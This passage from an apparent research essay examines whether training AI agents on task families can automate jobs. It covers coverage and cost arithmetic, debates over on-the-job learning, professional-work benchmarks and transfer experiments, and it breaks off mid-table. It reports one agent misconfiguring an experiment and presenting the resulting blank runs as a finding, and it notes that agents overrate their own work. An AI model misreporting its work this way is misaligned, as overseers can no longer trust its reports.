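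$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{N} 1/r} \approx \frac{\ln n + 0.577}{\ln N + 0.577}$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of families then adds about 16 percentage points. The result is very different if value falls as the square of the rank.

| Families trained | Value covered if it falls as 1/rank | Value covered if it falls as 1/rank² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 99.94% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 99.99% |
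| 100,000 | 84% | over 99.99% |

In the right-hand column, ten families account for 94% of the value, leaving hardly any long tail. Nobody has measured which curve is closer to real work.

Covering most of the value is also much easier than covering whole jobs. Suppose that a job consists of 20 tasks, about as many as O*NET lists for a typical occupation, and that each task has an independent 84% chance of being in a trained family. The chance that all 20 tasks are in trained families is $0.84^{20}$, or about 3%. The system could still do about 17 of the 20 tasks on average, which would be very valuable, but nearly every job would need a person for the rest. To cover half of these jobs completely, developers would have to raise the 84% to 96.6%, which would take about 610,000 families.

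This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the unusual tasks were all concentrated in certain jobs, training could cover up to 84% of jobs completely and leave the others to people. The true figure is presumably between that and the figure calculated under independence. The calculation also treats each family as either fully learned or not learned, whereas a real system would be reliable at some and mediocre at others.

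So far the list has stayed fixed. Suppose instead that developers have covered every existing family but need a year to catch up with new ones. If 1% of the work at any time belongs to new families, then 82% of twenty-task jobs contain nothing new. If the proportion is 5%, only 36% do. (The turnover in American job titles between 1940 and 2018 works out at roughly 1% of workers a year, although a new title need not involve new tasks.)

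A similarly rough estimate of the tail's cost assumes that each family takes 100 exercises, each costing $1,000 to make and $2,400 in computing, or $340,000 per family. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel who wrote with Kourabi), puts the annual pay of the world's knowledge workers in the tens of trillions of dollars. If the million families are together worth $10 trillion a year, even the least valuable is worth about $700,000 annually. Training a system on all of them would cost $340 billion and pay for itself quickly, provided the developers could collect most of that value.

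But if the same work divides into 100 million families, the least valuable is worth about $5,000 a year. Developers who wanted their money back within a year would stop after about 1.5 million families, which cover 78% of the value. So training AI one task family at a time works much less well if a lot of work is specific to a single firm or office.

### Skills that people learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel thinks a lot of work is like that. In a December 2025 essay, he argues that if models will soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, as people do, there is little point in building skills into them beforehand, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence is not close. People don't need a special training phase to rehearse every program they might ever use.

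Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether dots were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do it. Patel doesn't dispute this, but argues that the model would have to learn what macrophages look like on slides prepared this particular laboratory's way, and that the laboratory would then have another small task that needed its own training. A human assistant learns each of these tasks from a few corrections.

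The first half of the dilemma is too strong. Even if every copy of a model could learn to use a spreadsheet on the job, it would be more efficient to teach the model once and copy the result. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but replies that people underestimate how many skills are specific to a company. His argument is therefore much stronger against training models for rare task families than against training them for the most common ones.

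He also reads the developers' spending as evidence of what they expect. Automating AI research doesn't require a consultant's skill with slides, so if developers are paying to teach models that skill, they presumably doubt that models will learn it on their own. This is suggestive, but a company whose customers want slides this year might pay for the training even if it expected models to learn on the job in two years.

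### Work that is hard to practise

The cost estimate above assumed that developers can build practice for any task family if they spend enough. Dwarkesh Patel questions this assumption in his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He starts by asking why models had improved much more slowly at operating ordinary websites and programs than at coding, even though it is easy to check the results of such tasks, such as whether the right item was ordered.

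Patel's answer, which he calls "grindability", is that a domain must be replayable many times as well as checkable. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a half-finished program and have them all try to add the missing feature. The developer can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Agents can practice on copies of websites instead, and Patel expects models to become good enough at coding to make the copies themselves.

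No such copy exists for building a company, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. An attempt can take years, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to find out what made the difference. People can learn from a few such experiences, but models in training need vastly more examples (Patel's figure is about a million times as many).

Some parts of a purchasing clerk's job are easier to simulate for AI training than others. A developer can replay a bearing supplier's bankruptcy in a simulated inbox as often as they like. It is much harder to simulate whether driving a hard bargain with the next supplier will make that supplier less helpful three years later.

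Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, objects more broadly that practice data does not exist for most skills. The internet is full of descriptions of work and advice about it, but has few records of people doing it. Reed compares training on this material to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Coding is the major exception, because the text of a program is the finished work. Reed suggests that AI would have learned to code slowly if the internet had never existed, and thinks most other skills are in roughly that position. Models that learned from fewer examples would not help if there were no relevant examples.

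Reed thinks simulation would not fill the gap either. Whether a product is good depends partly on what customers turn out to want, which they reveal only by buying it or not. No simulator can contain that information before the product reaches the market. Reed also credits Herbie Bradley with the point that AI might change the mix of tasks as it spreads through the economy, which would raise the proportion of new families in the calculation above.

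Reed admits that some of this is a guess. The essay mainly argues against the idea that an AI system could become superintelligent at everything by doing AI research inside a data centre. It does not rule out training AI one industry at a time, and Reed suggests that AI companies may end up doing that by entering those industries themselves. The claim about missing data also seems too strong for ordinary office work. Handling a purchase order leaves a record in emails and forms, and the professionals whom Plato pays are producing practice data that the internet lacks. The objection is more convincing for work whose success depends on how strangers will react months later.

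Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the most detailed reply. It points out that if a thousand people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce over 300 years of experience per job in four months. Today's training methods might need much more, but Forethought expects AI systems to take over AI research first and find methods that learn from as few examples as people do. A network trained to play chess is hopeless at Go, but the same learning method can master both games, so a method developed on digital work could plausibly carry over to other work.

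Forethought acknowledges that firms might refuse to share their data, and that an AI system would have to follow the one person who does a job to learn skills specific to that role. Its argument is a good answer to Reed if the better learning methods are developed. But it defends the automation of work by giving up on preparing for each task family and relying on systems that learn quickly, as Patel said they would have to.

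### How developers might get around the problem

Slow learning is less of a handicap for a system that has to learn each thing only once. As Dwarkesh Patel acknowledges in the 2026 essay, developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. If a task family costs $340,000 to train and customers use it a billion times, the training costs about a thirtieth of a cent per use. But if a laboratory needs that training only to classify 500 slides in its own style, it costs $680 a slide.

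Developers can also keep finding and filling gaps in a model's skills, as Halluminate does for finance. One reader who replied to Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay imagined AI systems running this process themselves. Thousands of copies of a model would do real work and report what they were bad at, other copies would build training environments for the missing skills, and the next version would train on them. Each skill might take a thousand times as much data as a person needs, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting it, the system could learn a new job faster than a person. The reader made an exception for skills such as winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Under this scheme, each model may handle only a finite set of task families, but extending that set requires deciding which skills are missing and how to teach them, which looks a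 lot like open-ended subgoal generation.

Parts of the process are already automatic. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents a pipeline that generated 1,000 environments, made of code and databases, for training agents to use software tools. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which one agent builds a programming environment, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. In another system, agents break working software to produce examples of errors. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports better results than competing methods while using significantly fewer artificial environments.

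These examples mostly involve software, where running the code shows whether it works. An imaginary supplier is easy to generate, but making it haggle like a real one is harder. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained that many of the copied websites on the market were too buggy to be useful. Even with cheap environments, developers would still have to pay for computing. In the illustration above, making every exercise free would cut the cost of a task family by only 29%.

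### Learning from a long memory

Models might also learn on the job without further training. A language model can use whatever is in its context window (the text and images it can take into account at one time) without any change to its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training). If the window were large enough, it could hold a record of the model's first six months at a firm.

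Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much context is needed to hold months of work. At two screenshots per second, a million tokens hold only about half an hour of computer work. Ten billion would hold eight months of uninterrupted recording, or nearly three years of full-time work. Text is much more compact, and Epoch AI thinks about 40 million tokens might be enough for months of reading, speaking and thinking. At the time, models with million-token windows often became incoherent well before the window was full, and much longer windows were expensive to use. *When Memories Get Good* is more optimistic, and predicts that better use of notes and long contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027, without a theoretical breakthrough.

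Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tried to measure how much models learn this way. In one of their tests, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. It may make up to 15 queries per question and scores better if it needs fewer. An agent that remembers what the labels mean should get faster, although halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge goes out of date. To separate learning from general ability, they compared each system with a copy of itself that started every question afresh:

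$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

Across six kinds of work, the best system achieved 25% of the possible gain. This system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history left in the context window, beat systems with specially designed memories. A common failure was to reach a wrong conclusion early and keep it despite feedback.

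*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, is closer to a real job. It has 120 series of five assignments covering 89 professional roles, and later assignments build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series. Giving systems detailed feedback after a failure and a chance to try again raised the typical system's pass rate by only 5.3 percentage points. These scores are harder to interpret because an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it might fail for lack of skill even if it remembers everything. Together, the two tests suggest that mid-2026 models learned something on the job, but much less than they could have.

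Dwarkesh Patel doubts that longer contexts will be enough, because they require ever more memory and what is learned never becomes part of the model itself. His 2026 essay suggests training the model after each successful week of work to behave as it did when it had the whole week in context. More speculatively, a model could "dream" by building a simulation of its current job and practising there. Either method would need a model that is already competent enough to be useful at an unfamiliar job, and Patel thinks that training in many environments produces such a model. This softens his earlier dilemma, since skills built in beforehand could make learning on the job possible.

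### Two different bets

Developers who buy thousands of environments could be making either of two bets. The first is that training on enough task families will leave little valuable work outside them. The second, which Patel describes as the main research bet of the leading companies, is that practice in enough different environments will teach general problem-solving, including how to make progress for weeks on an unclear task and recover from mistakes. The resulting system could do work that no environment had covered.

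By the earlier arithmetic, a system trained on 100,000 families could complete about 3% of the twenty-task jobs if it couldn't improvise, 19% if it had a 50% chance of working out each unfamiliar task, and 72% if it had a 90% chance. With the same 90% chance, a system trained on only the top 1,000 families could complete 37%, far more than a system with a hundred times as many families that couldn't improvise.

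The environments a developer buys don't show which bet it is making, because a simulated accounting office could serve either. Buyers' preferences offer some hints. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics exercises are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. This suggests that buyers care about more than the skill an exercise directly teaches. But Wu expects the market to become more specialised by industry, which would make more sense if training in finance did little for a model's work in healthcare.

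## How well do AI agents do different kinds of work?

In principle, test results could show whether today's agents rely on learned task families or can also work out their own subgoals, since only the ability to work out subgoals should help much with unfamiliar jobs. But researchers have tested agents on some kinds of work far more than others.

### What researchers have tested

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared tests of AI agents with the American labour market. They used the O*NET database to classify the work in 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) by domain and by skill. The domain classification runs from 23 job families, such as management or law, down to occupations and their tasks. The skill classification ends in O*NET's 41 generalized activities, such as "Getting Information".

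The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, many of them nearly identical. Wang and colleagues sampled from the larger benchmarks until further samples added almost no new kinds of work, which left 10,288 tasks. A language model labeled each one with all the domains and skills it involved. When two people checked 90 of the tasks, agreement was about 90%.

Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills. That is 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 activities, so apparently one suitable task is enough for a whole family to count as covered. Some gaps are unsurprising because the classification includes manual work and nearly all of these agents work on computers. Coverage of skills is higher because the same activity turns up in many jobs. But the 41 activity labels are very coarse. Looking up a flight and questioning a reluctant witness both involve getting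 information, and success at the first doesn't show that an agent can do the second.

Within the areas they cover, the tests concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, mostly programming. Computing and mathematics account for 7.6% of American employment. Management, where 88% of tasks are digital, accounts for only 1.4% of the test examples. Law, where 70% of tasks are digital, accounts for 0.3%, or about 60 examples. The tests also focus mostly on getting information and working with computers, and very little on dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. For example, they cover a purchasing clerk's search through a price list well, but hardly cover the phone call in which the clerk persuades a supplier to deliver earlier.

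Wang and colleagues attribute this mostly to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to state and their results are easy to check. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) make a case for selective testing in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, arguing that anyone tracking the best models should test them where they will have the most impact. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for a buyer of expensive models, but it is less helpful for finding out whether a system can do work that nobody prepared it for.

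### Three tests of professional work

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compares three benchmarks meant to be closer to the work people are paid for.

OpenAI's GDPval is the broadest of these benchmarks. Experts in 44 mostly digital occupations, spread across nine large sectors of the American economy, wrote its 1,320 tasks. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quotation for a prospective client, using a spreadsheet of prices and international standards that the agent must find online. Epoch AI explains that an expert scores the agent's work by comparing it with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and judging whether one is better or they tie.

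APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals wrote these tasks too, then revised them to make them harder for AI. Most of the files the agent is given are irrelevant. For example, it might have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also contains another client's documents and other countries' privacy laws. An AI model checks the answer against a list of facts.

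The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had completed for clients. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of their features, took the freelancer 60 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

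| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts | Real freelance projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed | Only what is needed |
| Judge | Human experts | AI model with a rubric | Human evaluators |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

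Agents did far better on GDPval's tasks, which take people seven hours, than on APEX-Agents' tasks, which take two, so tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for agents. The comparison is rough because the two tests' scores mean different things. Still, finding the right document among many wrong ones seems to be a real difficulty for agents, and GDPval mostly removes it.

The February scores are out of date. GDPval had the least room for improvement then, because the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro already matched or beat the professional's 74% of the time. On APEX-Agents, the top score had risen from 30% to 75.5% by late September, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in first place. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Mercor had released a new version of the test in between. Agents did worse on Mercor's separate accounting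 test, where the best score was 61.8%.

### Freelance projects, from 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen the most. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to the required standard. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported higher rates for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

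Press reports, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The difference probably comes from unfinished testing. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that American export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. Thirty-five successes out of 218 would be 16.1%, and 38 out of 240 would be 15.8%.

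Both figures were soon out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, so the best score had more than doubled in about four months. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) points out that the test uses a restricted sample of projects and leaves out much of what employment involves, so the score does not mean that 41.3% of jobs are about to disappear.

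Some of the rise since 2025 comes from giving agents more time, better tools and feedback on their work. In the first round, according to Brand and Burnham, agents had one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and their computers had little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. A second agent also criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Extra time and software had not helped much on their own. Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored only about 4%.

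Two failures give a sense of what the standard means. A client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's attempt in July looked much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs were crude on closer inspection. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen.

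An AI judge could easily miss that kind of trick. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. It then passed far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Judging a 3D model properly means opening it in the right program and looking around, and agents did this poorly both when doing the projects and when judging them.

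### Clearly defined work and open-ended work

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three tasks to agents, which failed all of them (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job*). The larger Epoch Automation Reports followed in October. They covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it sets for employees.

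In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best-performing agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Their work was less useful than that score suggests. Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision, and someone still has to find the mistakes. The criteria that the agents met may also have been the easier ones.

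Fable 5.1 did reach the standard on one task. It could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that step and removed it from the test. This is sensible, but it makes the 65% harder to interpret. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that agents master, the average can stay well below 100% while agents take over more of the work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two models and four others had still not met Epoch's standard for employees.

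Agents generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones, which required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but designed a graphic so crowded that it was hard to read, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart. The examples showed how much to leave out, but the model apparently did not infer the rule.

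GPT-6 Astra made a different kind of mistake while running a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer, and then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher who saw so many blank answers would have checked whether the experiment was broken, which is a fairly ordinary subgoal. The agent either did not think of this check or did not recognise the blank answers as a reason to do it.

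Epoch calls a task open-ended if success is hard to define, which is different from the meaning in "open-ended subgoal generation". The steps in such a task might all be familiar. For example, a designer asked to tidy up a crowded chart may have done so hundreds of times. A task with a clear goal can also require steps that nobody has thought of. Hinchcliffe mentions, for example, that Fable 5.2 solved two problems in theoretical physics. So poor results on Epoch's open-ended tasks do not show that agents can't find new subgoals.

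A test called InnovationEval comes closer to the question. Agents had to discover a technique for training AI models that was new to them and as effective as one in a recent paper they had never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The goal was measurable and only the method was unknown, so this looks more like a failure of search. But the comparison is demanding, because the human technique was a published success and most ideas that people try in machine learning do not become papers. This first version of the test also used only one human technique, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would find something useful elsewhere.

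### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

Agents might fail mainly because long tasks have many steps, any of which can go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and about a 25% chance of completing 138. Halving its error rate would double the number of steps it could complete with the same chance of success. If this is the main reason agents fail, developers would need to make them more reliable at tasks they can already do, and missing task families would matter less.

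The nonprofit evaluator METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time of the tasks that the model completes half the time. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this measure to nine existing benchmarks. Leaving aside an adjustment for lucky guesses in multiple-choice tests, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

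$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \log_2(t/h)}}$$

where $h$ is the model's time horizon. Each time the task doubles in length, the odds of failure are $e^{\beta}$ times as high. On METR's own software tasks $\beta$ was about 0.6, which makes the odds of failure about 1.8 times as high with each doubling. The result is quite different from a chain of equally risky steps in which a single mistake is fatal.

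| Length of task compared with the horizon | METR's curve, $\beta = 0.6$ | Chain of equally risky steps |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 65% | 71% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 35% | 25% |
| Four times | 23% | 6% |
| Eight times | 14% | 0.4% |

So longer software tasks were harder for agents, but much less so than if one mistake always ruined the work. The curve is consistent with two explanations: agents may have noticed and fixed some of their mistakes, or tasks of the same length may vary so much in difficulty that some long ones are easy for agents throughout.

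METR also found large differences between domains. In software, mathematics contests and scientific questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. So a model that could do an hour of programming might fail at a minute or two of clicking through menus.

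Length was not always a good measure of difficulty. Models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones, probably because a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. On one test of freelance programming, the price of the job did not predict whether the model would succeed, which surprised METR. It concluded that a time horizon might not be appropriate for every domain.

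When the Center for AI Safety sorted the Remote Labor Index's projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents still couldn't transcribe a piece of music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some programming and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

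Other evidence from real use suggests the opposite. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate was lower on tasks that would take a person longer. But people choose what to bring to a chatbot, and they may soon stop bringing tasks it fails at, such as transcribing music. The remaining tasks would be more like METR's software tasks, where success depends on length.

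The findings are easier to reconcile if longer projects are harder within each kind of work but difficulty varies even more between kinds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent completes 60% of short programming projects and 30% of long ones, but only 4% of short audio projects and 2% of long ones. Its success rate halves with length in both kinds. But if programming makes up a quarter of the short projects and half of the long ones, the agent completes 18% of all short projects and 16% of all long ones, so the effect of length almost disappears in the total. The flat result on the Remote Labor Index therefore shows only that human time is a poor guide to difficulty across such a varied mixture, and extra steps may still make projects of a given kind harder.

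Wang and colleagues found signs of both effects. They estimated the number of steps in a task from records of agents' actions, not from how long the task takes people. Even in software engineering, where agents were strong, success fell sharply as the number of steps grew. Agents also had trouble finding information and coordinating with others, but this trouble was greatest in the simpler tasks, so a larger number of steps cannot explain it.

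One proposed remedy for long tasks is to split them up. An agent that can't reliably write a whole learning algorithm might manage each part separately. This works well if a person or another language model can choose the parts. The agent would then need less ability to plan, but whoever chose the parts would have to do that planning instead.

### Uneven abilities, and improvement almost everywhere

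Agents' abilities vary with the kind of task, even within one workplace. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their benchmark, yet found it poor at software engineering. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that Fable 5.2 is often as good as a human expert at computer work but falls well behind in parts of many tasks.

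This is roughly what we would expect if the systems had learned some task families and not others. But new models also tend to improve at very different kinds of work at the same time. Anthropic's published comparison covers 14 tests, in areas including programming, business workflows, simulated robotics and protein design. Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of the same model, scored higher than its predecessor on all 14. The gains ranged from under five percentage points on one measure of knowledge work to 37 on simulated robotics.

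Such a broad improvement could mean that some general ability grew, that Anthropic added training for many kinds of work at once, or that it chose tests on which the new model looked good. Comparing released models can't distinguish these explanations, because so much changes between versions.

### The goal usually comes with the task

GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index each give the agent a written request, so somebody has already decided what needs doing, as with O*NET's task statements. The agent works alone, hands in the result and gets no reply. A human freelancer would often ask the client a question, show a draft and learn that the client wanted something else.

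Brand and Burnham also point out that the tasks are isolated from the rest of the business, so the agent does not need to know the firm's strategy or remember which customers are difficult. They therefore expect agents that score highly to change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. If they are right, an agent could get a perfect score on these tests while people still supplied most of the goals.

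The agent may still need subgoals of its own. The earbuds brief specifies the animations but not how to build the case's hinge or what to do when the lighting looks wrong. A 60-hour project has many intermediate results, but as with the purchasing clerk, the score doesn't show how the agent arrived at them.

A few newer tests give agents less guidance on what to look for. *DAYJOB* (2026), from Surge AI, a company that sells training data, covers tax work in 50 simulated settings with 1,789 files. Agents have to find problems that the client did not raise. In one case, a woman who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that she could claim a tax break on either date, but didn't mention that if the sale was delayed, she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027.

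An experienced adviser might have warned her out of habit, following a rule such as "always tell the client when the relief runs out". So even noticing a question that nobody asked doesn't necessarily require open-ended subgoal generation.

### Why an agent fails

An agent can fail a project even when it has chosen the right subgoal, because it may be unable to carry it out. When METR looked at computer use in 2025, the developers of one leading test had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which can happen even when the agent has chosen the right button. Clicking was probably not the only difficulty, because agents also did badly on a test where they could read the contents of web pages as text.

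Agents' results also depend on their tools. The agents in the Remote Labor Index worked on Linux, which cannot run some professional design programs, such as Photoshop, so they had to use substitutes. In some early tests, the agents had to generate video with a separate model that was bad at displaying text, and its mistakes counted against them. A reader who replied to Hong and colleagues cited a breakdown of the first round's failures, in which 45.6% involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files. These categories don't show whether the agent planned badly or carried out a good plan badly.

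These weaknesses have shrunk, though it is hard to say how much that explains. Opus 5.5 scores almost as well as Fable 5.2 on part of a recent test of computer use (87.2% against 89.3%), but it completes only about half as many of the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra is nearly as good as Fable 5.2 at reading charts (71.0% against 73.4%), and it also completes about half as many. So neither skill alone seems to explain Fable 5.2's lead, though reading a chart is not much like judging whether a ring looks well made.

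A direct way to find out why an agent failed would be to give it a professional's list of subgoals and let it try again. If it succeeded, it had lacked the right subgoals. If it still failed, the problem was probably its tools, perception or skill at the individual steps.

The Remote Labor Index includes a rough version of this experiment, with a separate agent acting as critic. Agents tended to overrate their own work and seldom examined it critically. When the critic opened the files, compared them with the brief and listed the faults, the first agent often produced something better. It could already fix those faults but had not looked for them. In this case, developers could make the check a fixed part of every project instead of waiting for a model that checks its work unprompted.

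## Does training on some kinds of work carry over to others?

When a new model improves at many kinds of work at once, the cause could be transfer between them or separate training on each. Training can cover many kinds of work directly. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 training tasks for 612 occupations. In one task, an agent has to choose a supplier of shipping cartons, using demand forecasts to work out which price tier would apply. They had an AI model carry out the tasks, then trained three other models to imitate it.

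After the training, all three models did better on four benchmarks of professional work. On a version of GDPval that rates models on a scale like the one for chess players, one model rose from 879 to 1565. That gap means a judge should prefer its new work to its work from before the training about 98% of the time. But the training tasks covered all 23 major occupational groups, so they probably included work similar to that of most occupations in the benchmark. The results therefore don't show whether training on accounting and nursing makes a model any better at law.

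### Leaving a whole domain out

A developer with these tasks could find out by training two copies of the same model, one on everything and one on everything except law, and then testing both on legal work. Suppose the model scores $s_0$ on legal work before the training, $s_{\text{without}}$ after training on everything but law, and $s_{\text{with}}$ after training on everything. The share of the improvement that did not depend on legal exercises is

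$$T = \frac{s_{\text{without}} - s_0}{s_{\text{with}} - s_0}$$

If $T$ is close to 1, the developer hardly needed the legal exercises. If it is close to 0, law needs its own training, and if it is negative, the other training made the model worse at law.

To test whether training on other kinds of work carries over to law, the developer has to leave all legal work out of training. Many tests hold back only individual exercises, which often belong to task families the model has already been trained on. The test also has to compare copies of one model, not two released models.

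Even then, the domain is not completely new to the model, because language models first learn from huge amounts of text, including a lot about law. The test therefore measures only what later training on other work adds. A model can be good at work left out of this later training even if the training doesn't transfer at all.

### From one simulated world to another

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in two small Qwen2.5 language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using five text-based environments. In WebShop, an agent buys products from a simulated online shop, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it makes objects from recipes in the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it follows instructions in a small grid world.

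New tasks in a familiar environment gave the models little trouble. After training on only the easier WebShop tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. New environments were very different. This is how the same model did in WebShop after training in each of the five environments, with $T$ calculated from the scores:

| Trained in | Score in WebShop | $T$ |
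|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6% | |
| WebShop | 86.5% | |
| SearchQA | 47.1% | 32% |
| TextCraft | 38.3% | 17% |
| ALFWorld | 34.3% | 10% |
| BabyAI | 10.3% | −32% |

WebShop was one of the more favourable cases. Across all five environments, training raised the larger model's score by an average of 41 points in the environment where it had practised and 3.4 points in the others. For the smaller model, the averages were 51 and 3.3.

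Xi and colleagues looked at how training changed the agents' behavior. Before any training, the agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the important details and was better at finding them in long pages of results. That would help in any job with a search box, including a purchasing clerk's, but it is still a learned habit that suits several task families. Training on BabyAI did harm because it also taught the agent a habit, relying on the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step and the other environments do not provide.

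The results are more encouraging for a developer who wants to train a model on one task family after another. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5% in TextCraft, slightly better than a model trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them together. At this scale, a model could learn new tasks without losing its earlier skills.

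Training in a second environment did not lead to broad gains in the remaining ones, though. The benefits and harms mostly followed the same pattern as training in a single environment, and adding BabyAI after TextCraft cut the WebShop score from 38.3% to 23.0%. The order of training sometimes mattered a lot. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft than one trained in the opposite order, perhaps because BabyAI is easier and gives more feedback.

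### Which environments do the least damage?

At Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck. The model could hardly do anything in SciWorld at first, so they prepared one version of it with worked examples from every environment except Sokoban. They then gave copies of this version RL in one environment each. The success rates were as follows:

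| RL training in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
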